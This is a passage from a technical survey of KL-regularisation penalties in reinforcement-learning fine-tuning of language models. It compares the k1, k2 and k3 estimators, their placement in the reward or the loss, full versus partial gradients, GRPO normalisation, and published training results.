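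They regard k3 in the loss as a bug. *On the Design of KL-Regularized Policy Gradient Algorithms for LLM Reasoning* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) instead treats the direction of the KL as a design choice. A forward KL penalty is reasonable, but GRPO's formula is usually justified as an estimate of reverse KL, so someone who reads only the formula would expect the reverse KL optimum.

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking KL Regularization in RLHF*, describe differentiated k3 as a first-order approximation that replaces the correct weight, −log ρ, with 1 − ρ. The two weights agree when ρ is near 1. As the policy comes to favour a token much more than the reference does, 1 − ρ approaches 1 while −log ρ keeps growing, so they expect k3 to restrain the policy less late in training. The most common sample, token a, fits this description, with a weight of 0.375 instead of 0.470. However,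 the average pull towards the reference is stronger with k3, at 1.875 against 1.386, and 1.5 of it comes from token b, which the policy samples one time in five.

If the policy's probabilities move to 0.999 and 0.001, k3 weights the common token by 0.50 instead of 0.69, and the rare one by −499 instead of −6.2. Most batches of 100 tokens contain no rare token, and in those k3 looks like the weaker penalty. Liu and colleagues show that the variance of the weight 1 − ρ is χ²(π_ref‖π), the same divergence that made k3's value unreliable.

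k3 in the reward has a more serious fault. Its average gradient is the gradient of reverse KL minus the gradient of forward KL, which is 1.386 − 1.875 = −0.489 in the example. An optimiser that minimises this penalty makes a more likely, moving the policy further from the reference. With two tokens and an even reference, the sign is always wrong. If x is the policy's log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)), the reverse KL derivative is x and the forward KL derivative is sinh x, which is always larger in size. Close to the reference the difference is only about x³/6, so the fault barely shows at the start of training and grows as the policy drifts.

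Measurements against exact gradients agree with this algebra. Tang and Munos used random distributions over 100 outcomes and found that, as they averaged more samples, the error of the correct estimator kept shrinking, while the errors of k1 and k3 in the loss levelled off. Shah and colleagues ran 200 trials of 1,000 sequences each on their small model of binary sequences. Only k1 in the reward had low bias, and k3 in the reward had the highest bias. k1 in the loss had relatively low variance, but this is no advantage because its expected gradient is always zero.

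Some software uses different estimators for the penalty's reported value and its gradient. Yao and colleagues, who derived the arcsine objective for GRPO, describe an option in the training library verl that reports the value of k3 but backpropagates the gradient of k2. For a single token, both the value and the gradient are unbiased.

Liu and colleagues also suggest a penalty outside the KL family for developers who want bounded updates. The penalty is half the squared difference between the two models' probabilities, summed over outcomes, and its gradient weight, π − π_ref, always lies between −1 and 1. They derive it by treating the whole response as a single action. But any long response has a tiny probability under both models, which makes the weight nearly zero. For example, a response of 100 tokens, each with probability 0.8, has a probability of about 2 × 10⁻¹⁰. The weight is therefore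 useful only when computed separately for each token.

### The partial gradient and the future term

For whole responses, the chain rule writes reverse KL as a sum of token-level divergences K(s_t) = KL(π(· | s_t)‖π_ref(· | s_t)) over the policy's own prefixes. The policy now affects each term through its next-token distribution at s_t and through the probability of reaching s_t. The product rule gives

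∇KL(π‖π_ref) = Σ_t E_π[∇K(s_t)] + Σ_t E_π[∇log π(y_t | s_t) · Σ_{j>t} K(s_j)]

The first sum is the partial gradient, which holds the prefixes fixed. The second sum, the future term, weights each token by the divergence at the prefixes that follow it. Earlier divergences drop out because they are already determined when the policy samples y_t, and ∇log π averages to zero at any given prefix.

In the two-token example, the partial derivative with respect to p, the probability that the first token is a, is 1.386. The later divergence is 0.193 after a and zero after b, so raising p also adds 0.193 to the later penalty per unit of probability, and the full derivative is 1.579. The term that the partial derivative omits is small here because only one token follows. If 100 tokens with a divergence of 0.193 each followed a, and no divergence followed b, that term would be 19.3 and the full derivative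 20.7, but the partial derivative would still be 1.386.

Replacing each exact divergence with the sampled log ratio ℓ_j = log[π(y_j | s_j)/π_ref(y_j | s_j)] gives what Tang and Munos call the cumulative estimator:

Σ_t (Σ_{j≥t} ℓ_j) · ∇log π(y_t | s_t)

The cumulative version puts k1 in the reward and credits each token with its own log ratio and those that follow. A simpler version multiplies the response's total log ratio by the gradient of its total log-probability. Both are unbiased, because the terms that the cumulative version drops, almost half of the total, average to zero. Those terms can be very noisy. Suppose a response has 101 independent tokens, each with two possible values that have probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 under the policy and 0.5 each under the reference. The derivative for the last token then has a standard deviation of 49 in the simpler version and 1.6 in the cumulative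 one. The cumulative version doesn't reduce the noise for the first token, which has no earlier terms to drop.

Tang and Munos also reduce the noise by subtracting the average log ratio of the other responses to the same prompt. The cumulative version would need a good baseline for each token, which they note is hard to compute.

The table shows the derivative for each placement, averaged over whole responses. The last column is the derivative with respect to the probability of a second *a* after a first *a*.

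| Estimator and placement | What it estimates | First token | Second token after a |
|---|---|---|---|
| k1 in the reward | Full gradient of reverse KL | 1.579 | 1.109 |
| k1 in the loss | Nothing | 0 | 0 |
| Token k2 in the loss | Partial gradient of reverse KL | 1.386 | 1.109 |
| Whole-response k2 in the loss | Full gradient of reverse KL | 1.579 | 1.109 |
| Token k3 in the loss | Forward KL gradients on the policy's prefixes | 1.875 | 1.500 |
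| Whole-response k3 in the loss | Full gradient of forward KL | 1.875 | 0.938 |
| Token k3 in the reward | Full reverse KL gradient minus the token k3 loss gradient | −0.296 | −0.391 |

Liu and colleagues recommend k1 in the reward and k2 in the loss as interchangeable. Their proof treats the whole response as a single action, so the equivalence holds only if the code sums the response's token log ratios before squaring. The natural way to write a token-level loss is to square each token's log ratio and then sum, which gives the partial gradient instead.

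Using the token-level k3 estimator as a loss term, as GRPO does, gives gradients of the forward KL at each token, on prefixes sampled from the policy. Sequence-level forward KL requires prefixes sampled from the reference. The reference reaches the prefix a with probability 0.5, while the policy reaches it with probability 0.8, so the table lists 0.938 for sequence-level forward KL and 1.500 for the k3 loss. Tang and Munos conclude that the k3 loss doesn't produce even a partial gradient of any existing sequence-level divergence. It does produce the partial gradient of one of the mixed pairings, token-level forward KL on the policy's prefixes, which had a value of 0.402 in the example.

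A partial gradient isn't the gradient of any penalty. Let q be the policy's probability of a second a after a first one. If two derivatives come from a single smooth function, the rate at which the p-derivative changes with q must equal the rate at which the q-derivative changes with p. For reverse KL, the partial p-derivative doesn't depend on q, so its rate is 0, while the q-derivative is p · log(q/(1 − q)), which changes with p at a rate of 1.386. For token k3 in the loss, the two rates are 0 and 1.875. The full gradient meets this condition because its p-derivative includes a future term that changes with q at a rate of exactly 1.386.

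With k3 in the reward, the correction ρ_t − 1 at each token averages to zero when multiplied by the gradient of any other token's log-probability. Only its product with the same token's gradient remains, and this averages to minus the gradient that k3 would give in the loss. The extra term therefore opposes the penalty at every prefix. Shah and colleagues note that using the estimator in both the reward and the loss recovers the correct gradient up to a normalising factor, because both parts of the gradient are then present.

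### Other token-level divergences

Yao and colleagues extend the split to any differentiable f. Let v_t = π(y_t | s_t)/π_ref(y_t | s_t) be a token's ratio and d_t = f(v_t)/v_t the one-sample estimate of the token-level f-divergence. Their Theorem 4.1, translated into these terms, says that the gradient of the regularised objective gives ∇log π(y_t | s_t) the weight

A_t − β · [f′(v_t) + Σ_{j>t} d_j]

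where A_t is the token's advantage from the reward. The local term is f′(v_t), the same derivative that f-DPO puts in place of the logarithm in DPO. It combines the direct derivative of d_t, which is f′(v_t) − d_t, with the d_t that comes from the change in sampling. A loss that differentiates only the sampled d_t misses the second piece even at a single token. For reverse KL, f′(v_t) is log v_t + 1 and the 1 averages out, so the weight reduces to the cumulative estimator.

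With k3 as the token penalty, the local term is again the log ratio, and k3 appears only in the sum over later tokens. Yao and colleagues prefer k1 for that sum because k3 is never negative, so a sum of k3 values always penalizes the token. This doesn't bias the gradient, because the part of the sum that doesn't depend on the choice of token averages out. It does add noise unless the software subtracts a suitable baseline.

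The theorem gives the full gradient of a token-level penalty on the policy's own prefixes, but that penalty is a sequence-level divergence only for KL. For chi-squared in the two-token example, the penalty's derivative with respect to the first token's probability is 2.76 (2.40 from the local term and 0.36 from the future term), while the derivative of sequence-level chi-squared is 3.55. The theorem doesn't cover total variation because the function that defines it has a corner at 1.

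The theorem also sums the penalties over a response, whereas the GRPO objective that Yao and colleagues start from divides that sum by the response's length. Choosing a different token can change the length, and therefore the weight on every earlier penalty, so with this division the earlier terms no longer drop out exactly.

### Group normalisation

PPO folds the penalty into the reward before it computes advantages. Yao and colleagues argue that GRPO must not do this. GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward from each reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. For right-or-wrong rewards, this leads to the arcsine objective described earlier. They take the target to be 2 · arcsin √p − β · KL, where p is now the success probability. The factor 1/√(p(1 − p)) multiplies the reward term in this target's gradient but not the penalty term. If the penalty is already in the reward,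 dividing by the standard deviation rescales both.

They therefore compute the advantage from the plain reward and add the penalty afterwards. In their method, FRPO, the weight for token t is

A^GRPO − β · Σ_{j≥t} ℓ_j

where A^GRPO is the normalised reward of the response. This takes about ten extra lines of code and no extra passes through either model.

The FRPO paper's algebra holds if the reward is binary and the group is large enough for its mean and standard deviation to equal the true ones. Whether the usual order of operations is an error depends on which optimum the developer wants. The paper's appendix shows that with the penalty in the reward, the average update for a prompt is the gradient of p − β · KL, divided by the standard deviation of the combined reward. This update has the same direction as the gradient of the ordinary penalised objective, whose optimum for each prompt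 is the tilted reference with β unchanged. FRPO preserves GRPO's arcsine objective, so its optimum has the coefficient β · √(p(1 − p)) instead.

They also object that putting the total KL in the reward gives every token in a response the same weight and so destroys the token-level information. But the terms that the cumulative estimator removes average to zero, so keeping them increases the variance of the gradient estimate without changing its expected value.

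A more practical problem is that real groups are small, for example five responses per prompt. If all five are correct, plain GRPO gives every response an advantage of zero. With the penalty in the reward, the five combined rewards differ only in their penalties, each β times the response's log ratio, and dividing by the standard deviation cancels β. If the log ratios differ by about 1 nat and β is 0.01, reward differences of about 0.01 become advantages of about 1, as large as those from a real difference in correctness. At a success rate of 90%, 59% of groups of five are entirely correct.

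The same thing happens near the tilted reference, which is the policy's optimum. At that optimum, the reward minus β times the log ratio is the same for every response to a prompt. As the policy approaches it, the standard deviation therefore tends to zero and the normalised update doesn't shrink. Either effect could contribute to the training collapse Yao and colleagues saw when they put the penalty in GRPO's reward, and neither depends on their choice of target.

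### Full or partial gradient

Tang and Munos, Shah and colleagues, and Yao and colleagues use the gradient of a complete objective as the standard, so they treat the missing future term as an error. Most distillation methods omit the term on purpose. Agarwal and colleagues do so for stability and to reduce computation, and Zhang and Ba's argument for token-level control also supports omitting it.

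Leaving out the future term is most justified when later divergences hardly depend on the current token. In the example with 101 independent tokens, the future term for the first token is exactly zero, so the partial derivative of 1.386 is correct. A one-sample estimate of it has a standard deviation of 1.6. The cumulative estimator has the same average, but the 100 later log ratios raise its standard deviation to 49, or to about 14 after subtracting their mean. Even with the mean subtracted, it needs about 75 times as many samples as the partial estimator for the same accuracy. The partial gradient can also use the full vocabulary at each prefix, which removes the noise from sampling the token.

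When the first token determines the later penalty, the cumulative estimate can be more accurate than the partial one. If the 100 divergent tokens follow only the token a, the partial estimate has a bias of 19.3, which averaging more samples does not reduce. The cumulative estimate has a standard deviation of about 10 with a single response, so it is more accurate even without averaging. In the original two-token example, the bias is 0.193. The partial estimate then has the lower mean squared error with one or two samples, and the cumulative estimate has the lower error with three or more.

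The formula with K(s_j) gives the full gradient without sampled log ratios, using exact token-level divergences for both the local and the future part. In the two-token example, this reduces the standard deviation of the full derivative from 1.62 to 0.10. For the 101 independent tokens, later divergences are the same for every response, so a baseline removes the noise they add. The remaining noise comes from real differences between the paths that follow a token. This method requires comparing the distributions over the full vocabulary at every position.

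The effect of the bias also depends on the objective. In distillation without a reward, if the student can match its teacher exactly, the bias changes only the path training takes, since both gradients are zero at the match. With a reward, the bias also changes where training stops. For example, with a reward of 1 for aa and β = 0.25, following the partial gradient of reverse KL leads to probabilities of 0.963 for aa, 0.018 for ab and 0.010 each for ba and bb. The true optimum is 0.948 for aa and 0.017 for each of the others. The policy picks a as the first token too often because the partial gradient ignores how that choice affects the second token's divergence.

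In longer responses, the error can reverse which option training favours. Suppose that starting with *a* earns 0.5 more reward on average than starting with *b*, but leads to 19.3 nats of later divergence, and that β is 0.05. The extra penalty is 0.96, which outweighs the extra reward. If the later behaviour is held fixed, training with the full gradient converges to a probability of about 0.0001 for *a*, while training with the partial gradient converges to 0.99995.

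A similar trade-off arises when a student model is too small to match its teacher, even if training uses no reward. The full gradient trains the student to avoid prefixes where it imitates the teacher badly. Ending the response early is one way to avoid them, but the full gradient also penalizes the student for stopping where the teacher rarely would. The partial gradient only improves the student at the prefixes it already reaches.

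### Gradients from old samples

The results so far assume that the current policy π generated the responses. If an older policy μ generated them, even k1 is no longer harmless in the loss, because its average gradient becomes −∇KL(μ‖π). Minimising it therefore pushes π further from μ.

The usual remedy multiplies each token's term by the ratio π/μ, but the result depends on whether the software differentiates the ratio. Zhang and colleagues identify a missing weight of this kind in GRPO's KL term. Shah and colleagues describe adding the weighted estimate, (π/μ) · k1 or (π/μ) · k3, to the loss. Averaging either one over samples from μ gives Σ π · k, where the policy appears only in the formula and not in the sampling, so differentiating the whole product, including the ratio, produces both parts of the gradient. Liu and colleagues instead convert the loss into an equivalent constant weight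 on ∇log π, which is 1 − ρ for k3, then multiply that weight by π/μ and clip the ratio as PPO does for a reward.

The table gives the average derivative for the first token when the samples come from the reference model. The correct value is 1.386.

| Term | No ratio | Ratio held constant | Ratio differentiated |
|---|---|---|---|
| k3 in the loss | 3.98 | 1.875 | 1.386 |
| k1 in the loss | −1.875 | 0 | 1.386 |
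| k1 in the reward | 2.58 | 1.386 | not applicable |

Liu and colleagues' correction to the k3 loss removes the effect of the old samples but keeps the forward KL gradient that k3 has on fresh ones. The weighted loss instead restores the reverse KL gradient. This is consistent with Zhang and colleagues' result that k3 is exactly the "unnormalised" KL, Σ [π · log(π/π_ref) − π + π_ref]. For distributions that sum to 1, the last two terms cancel, so the unnormalised KL has the same value and full gradient as reverse KL.

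The differentiated ratio contributes the part of the gradient that a plain k3 loss leaves out, even on fresh samples, where the ratio equals 1.

As with estimates of the value, token ratios leave the prefixes uncorrected. If the reference wrote the samples, the prefix a has weight 0.5 instead of 0.8, and the derivative for the second token is 0.693 instead of 1.109. The error in the future term is worse. Yao and colleagues multiply each token's whole weight, including the later log ratios, by that token's ratio alone, and describe this as a first-order correction. But the later tokens still come from the reference, μ. In the example, the average log ratio after a is 0.193 when the policy writes the second token and −0.223 when the reference does, so the future term has the wrong sign and the first token's derivative falls to 1.163 instead of rising to 1.579. The error would be much smaller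 in their training, where the policy changes little between successive updates. Exact token-level divergences at the later prefixes avoid the error in this example because they don't depend on which model chose the second token, but in longer responses the later prefixes would still need reweighting.

Ratios over whole responses correct all of this but introduce the exponential variance described earlier. Tang and Munos cite earlier work showing that, without these ratios, the squared log ratio of the whole response is the only penalty that leaves the optimal policy intact when another policy supplied the samples. At the optimum, the reward minus β times the log ratio is the same constant for every response, which is the property of the tilted reference that caused problems for group normalisation. Subtracting that constant as a baseline gives every response a weight of zero, so the update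 vanishes whichever model wrote the responses. This argument fails if the software squares each token's log ratio separately. Away from the optimum, the average update is generally not the gradient of the penalised objective.

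## Training runs that compare penalties

In published training runs, training often fails when a penalty's average gradient is zero or has the wrong sign, which confirms the clearest predictions about gradients. The runs are less useful for choosing between penalties that train stably, because most compare methods at a fixed β, use few repeats, and change several things at once. The reward-trained models have between 1.5 and 30 billion parameters, and their answers can be checked by a program. None of the runs uses a learned reward model, where the main reason for a penalty is to limit over-optimisation.

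### k1 and k3 in the reward and in the loss

Shah and colleagues ran the most systematic comparison. They trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on the 7,500 training problems in MATH, a collection of competition mathematics questions. They set β to 0.05, 0.1, 0.3 or 1. The policy generated five responses of up to 1,024 tokens to each problem. They used each batch for one update, so the samples came from the current policy. Each response's baseline was the average reward of the other responses to the same problem.

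| Estimator and placement | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| k1 in the reward | Stable | Stable |
| k1 in the loss | Unstable at β = 0.3 and 1 | Unstable at β = 0.05, 0.3 and 1 |
| k3 in the reward | Partial or complete collapse at every β | Partial or complete collapse at every β |
| k3 in the loss | Stable | Stable |

(A figure caption gives 0.1 and 1 as the unstable settings for Qwen with k1 in the loss, but the text describes the run at 0.1 as stable.)

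With k3 in the reward, the penalty pushes the policy away from the reference, so the collapse is expected from the algebra. With k1 in the loss, the penalty's average gradient is zero, and the stable Qwen runs performed about as well as training without a penalty. Shah and colleagues suggest that the other runs failed because the term adds noise. But the noise grows with β, and Llama failed at β = 0.05 but was stable at 0.1, so chance differences between runs probably also contributed.

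With four updates per batch instead of one, Qwen collapsed at every β when k1 was in the loss. Noise is one possible cause. Another is that the samples come from an older copy of the policy after the first update, and the k1 loss then pushes the current policy away from that copy. Training with k1 in the reward remained stable with four updates per batch.

k1 in the reward and k3 in the loss produced similar accuracy curves on the MATH test set during training. After 250 steps, Shah and colleagues compared the resulting models on two sets of mathematics problems, MATH500 and MATH², and on college physics, chemistry and biology questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam. k1 in the reward did better on every test. The paper shows the accuracies only in charts, but the text gives the average relative gains over k3 in the loss at β = 0.05:

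| Model | Mathematics | Physics, chemistry and biology |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 6.21% | 19.06% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 15.94% | 3.65% |

A relative gain of 6.21% would raise an accuracy of 50% to 53.1%. Qwen gained most outside mathematics, but Llama gained most within it, so the results don't show that a correct gradient is especially helpful on unfamiliar subjects. The three science tests are also small, with 113 to 165 questions each. The scores average 32 answers per question over three seeds, but it is unclear from the description whether the seeds are separate training runs or repeated evaluations of one trained model.

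A further experiment on Qwen, with β = 0.1 and 150 training steps, is better evidence that the gradient itself matters. Shah and colleagues put the same estimator in both the reward and the loss, which gives the correct gradient for both k1 and k3. Both versions performed about as well as k1 in the reward alone, and all three outperformed k3 in the loss alone. Training collapses with k3 only in the reward, but adding k3 to the loss as well made it one of the better configurations.

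They also tested asynchronous training, which saves time by generating responses while the optimiser is still updating the policy, so the responses come from an older copy of it. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on MATH and Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 on Countdown, a puzzle about reaching a target number by arithmetic, with a β of 0.005 and an asynchrony level of 10, which they describe as high. None of the four configurations has the correct sequence-level gradient on old samples, but as before, training was stable with k1 in the reward or k3 in the loss, and unstable with k1 in the loss, k3 in the reward, or no penalty. They ran the final tests on the Qwen2.5-7B models, where k1 in the reward again scored higher than k3 in the loss.

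### Equal β and equal divergence

Tang and Munos first tested the estimators on distributions over 100 outcomes, where they could compute the exact gradient and the optimal policy. They used four samples per update and repeated every experiment 100 times. When the policy started away from the reference and there was no reward, the divergence grew with k1 in the loss and shrank with k3 in the loss, though more slowly than with the correct gradient. With random rewards, the correct gradient brought the policy close to the tilted reference, and closer still with 16 or 64 samples per update. With the biased gradient from k3 in the loss, adding samples stopped bringing the policy closer to the tilted reference but kept bringing it closer to the forward KL optimum.

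Tang and Munos trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model on the same MATH problems and plotted its training reward against its sequence-level KL from the reference. Putting k1 in the loss led to the most divergence at a given reward. Putting k3 in the loss and using the correct gradient, both with β = 0.001, produced nearly the same curve. They suggest that these two curves matched because the policy stayed close enough to the reference for forward and reverse KL to be nearly equal.

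This appears to conflict with the large gains that Shah and colleagues report for the same Llama model and training problems. Their larger β does not explain the difference. With rewards between 0 and 1, a policy that scores at least as well as the reference on the penalised objective has a sequence-level KL of at most 1/β. This bound is 20 nats at β = 0.05 and 1,000 nats at β = 0.001. Forward and reverse KL should therefore differ less at the larger β, unless a few tokens change a lot.

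A more likely explanation is that the two papers hold different quantities equal. Two methods can follow the same curve of reward against divergence but end at different points on it with the same β. In the two-token example, the first-token gradient is 1.875 for k3 in the loss and 1.579 for k1 in the reward, so the same β restrains the policy by different amounts. Shah and colleagues found that accuracy fell as β rose for both methods, so their k3 models may have scored lower partly because k3 held them closer to the reference.

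Their measurements fit this explanation but don't establish it. Qwen's forward KL from the reference stayed lower with k3 in the loss, but forward KL is also what that loss reduces most directly. They say these measurements don't explain the difference in performance. Separating the effect of the gradient's direction from that of the restraint's strength would require comparing held-out accuracy at equal divergence, with several training runs per setting. Tang and Munos matched the divergence but plotted training reward, and Shah and colleagues measured held-out accuracy at equal β.

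### Penalties for later tokens

The clearest test of the future term, which token-level losses omit, is a distillation experiment by Tang and Munos. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to match a 70-billion-parameter one on the smaller model's own responses to MATH problems. The correct token-level gradient reduced the sequence-level reverse KL, while the k3 loss made little progress. Including the later log ratios from the future term reduced the KL faster, and either subtracting a baseline or dropping the earlier log ratios improved the result further. But they scored each method on the same KL that the full gradient minimises, so the experiment doesn't show that the trained model gives better answers.

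Yao and colleagues tested the future term with a reward. They used Qwen3 base models of 1.7, 4 and 30 billion parameters, the largest of which is a mixture-of-experts model, and trained them on about 12,000 mathematics problems. Their main measure is pass@16, the percentage of problems for which at least one of 16 attempts is correct. The table averages the models' scores on six benchmarks.

| Training | 1.7B | 4B | 30B |
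|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36.2 | 47.5 | 55.6 |
| GRPO without a penalty | 49.5 | 59.1 | 64.6 |
| GRPO with a local penalty in the loss | 50.9 | 68.3 | 61.8 |
| GRPO with the penalty in the reward | Collapse | Collapse | Collapse |
| FRPO | 52.2 | 66.6 | 72.6 |

FRPO, the method that includes the future term, did best on all six benchmarks with the 30-billion-parameter model. With the 4-billion-parameter model, the local penalty did better on average, leading by 5.4 points on the 2024 AIME, a 30-problem competition, and by 8.7 points on the 2025 one. Without more runs, it is hard to tell whether the benefit of FRPO depends on model size or varies by chance. The standard deviations in the paper come from resampling the evaluation results, so they don't measure variation between training runs. That variation may be large, since the 4-billion-parameter model with the local penalty scored 50.9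 on the 2025 AIME, higher than any version of the 30-billion-parameter model.

Apart from the future term, FRPO also differs from the local penalty by applying the ratio between the new and old policies to the penalty, which the usual GRPO loss does not do. If the local penalty was k3, as is usual in GRPO, the two methods also use different KL directions at each token.

An ablation (an experiment that changes one part of a method) on the 1.7-billion-parameter model gives more reason to suspect that some of the differences in scores are due to chance. Yao and colleagues prefer k1 for the later penalties, but a version with reverse k3 averaged 52.4 across the six benchmarks, about the same as FRPO with k1, which averaged 52.2. Subtracting a baseline from k3 should have reduced the noise, but the average fell to 47.9.

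The baseline is invalid, which is a more basic problem than the coarseness they blame. For each token, it multiplies the average KL per token by the number of tokens left in the response. That number depends on the token the policy has just chosen, so subtracting the baseline changes the average gradient and favours tokens that lead to longer responses. The lower score is therefore weak evidence about valid baselines.

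The collapse with the penalty in the reward is compatible with Shah and colleagues' finding that this placement was the most reliable. The collapse probably happened because GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, which can inflate tiny differences in the penalty. Shah and colleagues used no such division, either in the baseline for their single-update experiments or in Dr. GRPO, the variant they used for asynchronous training. However, neither paper tested the same penalty with and without the division.

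Zhang and Ba's case for token-level penalties is harder to reconcile with those experiments. Their direct evidence is that WARP, the sequence-level method, scored only 10.6% on question answering with a search engine. But the model scored 5.9% before training, so it hardly learned, which could have happened for many reasons. PPO, which usually counts later log ratios too, reached 30.3% on the same tests. If PPO counted them here, penalising later tokens cannot by itself explain WARP's low score.

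Response length may account for some of the disagreement. Adding later log ratios makes the gradient noisier in longer responses, and the single-update runs of Shah and colleagues capped responses at 1,024 tokens. Using k1 in the reward still did better in their asynchronous runs, which allowed up to 4,096 tokens, but typical responses may have been much shorter. None of these papers includes a direct test, which would compare training with the full and the partial gradient of reverse KL at several response lengths, using the same reward, reference and advantage calculation.

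### Sampling noise and the direction of KL

Zhang and Ba's other experiments suggest that noise in the penalty can matter as much as bias. The table gives Qwen2.5-3B's average scores on the seven search datasets. The moving reference is the moving average of the policy's weights, and the top-k methods use k = 32 with one sampled tail token.

| Reference | Penalty | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed | k3 (GRPO) | 31.2% |
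| Moving | k3 | 34.8% |
| Moving | Top-k reverse KL | 36.4% |
| Moving | Top-k reverse KL with an extra entropy term | 42.5% |
| Moving | Top-k forward KL | 42.3% |
| Moving | Top-k forward KL with an extra entropy term | 42.4% |

The most informative comparison is between k3 and top-k forward KL, both with a moving reference. On fresh samples, the two penalties have the same average gradient. The top-k version is much less noisy, and its score was 7.5 points higher. Dropping the sampled token introduces a small bias but lowered the average only from 42.3% to 42.2%.

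Most of the gain came from questions that require combining several facts. On HotpotQA, GRPO scored 29.7%, k3 with the moving reference 34.5%, and top-k reverse KL 36.0%. The other three methods scored between 44.8% and 45.8%. The gap suggests that the higher-scoring runs learned a search strategy that the others missed. Each method has only one score, so it is unclear how reliably each penalty leads to that strategy.

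The two reverse KL runs complicate the claim that correct gradients train better models. One includes an extra term that moves probability from the 32 exactly computed tokens to the rest of the vocabulary. The top-k estimator contains this term as a bias unless it is corrected. Zhang and Ba derive a correction that removes the term, then show that keeping it raises the score by 6.1 points. The unbiased version estimates the intended penalty more faithfully, but that penalty was evidently not the best one for this task. Shah and colleagues found the opposite pattern with k3 in the loss, so whether a bias helps or hurts depends on where it pushes the policy.

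Zhang and Ba conclude that forward KL generally works better than reverse KL unless the entropy term is present. Entropy measures how widely a model spreads its probability over possible tokens. In their runs, forward KL kept the policy's entropy higher for most of training. Yao and colleagues, however, found that reverse KL did better in FRPO runs with the 1.7-billion-parameter model. They think forward KL kept entropy higher than is useful for mathematics.

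The tasks may favour different amounts of exploration, but the estimators also differ. Yao and colleagues estimated forward KL from single tokens and included later penalties, while Zhang and Ba computed most of it exactly at each prefix and ignored later penalties. Estimates of forward KL from a single token sampled from the policy can be very noisy, so sampling noise may have hurt forward KL in the mathematics runs as much as its direction did.

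### Divergences other than KL

No published run appears to compare sequence-level and token-level versions of the same non-KL divergence when training with a reward. For example, the large differences between the two chi-squared penalties are mathematical predictions that nobody seems to have tested on a language model.

The closest experiment in these papers replaces the reward term with non-KL divergences. Zhang and Ba point out that an ordinary policy gradient minimises a reverse KL from the policy to a version of the sampling policy tilted by the reward. They replace this KL with other f-divergences between distributions over whole responses. When the tilt is so strong that only the best responses to each prompt keep any probability, most of these divergences only change the weight of each prompt. Reverse KL weights all prompts equally, while squared Hellinger gives each prompt a weight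 of 1/√p, where p is the policy's success rate on that prompt, so a prompt it solves 10% of the time counts three times as much as one it solves 90% of the time.

Some of these weightings learned faster than the standard advantage. However, the experiment used token-level forward KL throughout as the penalty that kept the policy near the reference. It therefore shows that a sequence-level f-divergence can be practical when it compares the few responses sampled for a prompt, but not how such a divergence would work as a penalty.

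Most of the evidence on other token-level divergences comes from distillation. In 2023, Wen and colleagues tested their f-DISTILL losses on four text-generation datasets, using models that are small by current standards. On DART, where the task is to describe structured data in words, they measured BLEU4, a score from 0 to 100 for overlap with human-written text. Total variation scored 46.95, forward KL 46.24 and reverse KL 45.63. The full range is 1.32 points, so the choice of divergence had a modest effect.

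The total variation experiments show that minimizing the token-level upper bound can produce a good student. The Jensen–Shannon experiments used the plain token-level mixture. Neither set of experiments included a sequence-level version for comparison.

Zucchet and Linderman separated the effect of the divergence from that of the source of the prefixes. They found that the student's entropy falls because of the token-level divergence, not because the prefixes are sampled from the student. Results from reward-based runs are mostly consistent with this. Shah and colleagues measured lower entropy with k1 in the reward, which applies reverse KL, than with k3 in the loss, and Zhang and Ba found the same ordering with their top-k penalties. But Yao and colleagues report that FRPO, which uses reverse KL, ended with higher entropy than the local loss on their 30-billion-parameter model. A reward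 also changes entropy, so the direction of the penalty doesn't determine it alone.

The distillation results transfer only partly to training with a reward, where the penalty changes the optimum even for a model that could match its reference exactly. Also, a student usually starts far from its teacher and gets closer, while a policy trained with a reward starts at the reference and moves away. A divergence that is noisy at large ratios therefore causes the most trouble early in distillation and late in reward training.

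Reward training can also push a policy toward changes that the penalty barely measures, if those changes increase the reward. In distillation, a loss with the same weakness only leaves the student with little guidance about such changes. A good BLEU4 score for total variation in distillation therefore doesn't show that a total variation penalty would prevent a policy from exploiting a few decisive tokens.

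### Training without a reference penalty

The choice of penalty matters less if training works equally well without one, and whether it does depends on the set-up. In experiments by Yao and colleagues, adding the local penalty raised the average pass@16 by 1.4 points for the smallest model and 9.2 for the middle one, but lowered it by 2.7 for the largest. The penalty raised scores on all six benchmarks with the 4-billion-parameter model and lowered all six with the 30-billion-parameter model, although FRPO's penalty raised them.

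When Shah and colleagues used fresh samples, the smallest β they tried gave the best results. Accuracy fell as β rose on the physics, chemistry and biology tests as well as on mathematics. A penalty against forgetting would be expected to help on the science tests, so at these strengths it seems to have lowered accuracy more than it protected it. These tests cover a narrow range of college science, so we can learn little from them about whether the model kept its writing quality or other abilities.

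The penalty had a different benefit in asynchronous training, which uses old samples. Even a β of 0.005 could stabilise it. The penalty can help here even if staying close to the reference model has no value in itself. If the current policy and the older copy that generated the responses are both near the reference, they are also near each other, which reduces the error from using old samples. Directly limiting the distance between those two models might work as well, but Shah and colleagues didn't compare the two approaches. They do mention earlier work in which regularly resetting the reference closed the performance gap between training with and without a penalty.

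Zhang and Ba also found that a small positive β was needed to prevent collapse when they trained all of a model's parameters. Their gains with a moving reference suggest that the penalty doesn't have to keep the policy close to its starting point. They report gains on mathematics as well as on the search tasks. A 1.5-billion-parameter model averaged 50.3% over six datasets with GRPO and 52.8% with their method.

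Developers are nevertheless moving away from the reference penalty in both software and published recipes. Shah and colleagues report that the KL loss appears to have been removed from Prime-RL, the library they used for asynchronous training. Lambert's list of recipes without a penalty includes much larger models than any in these comparisons. These recipes show that large-scale training can succeed without a reference penalty, but not how the same runs would have performed with one.
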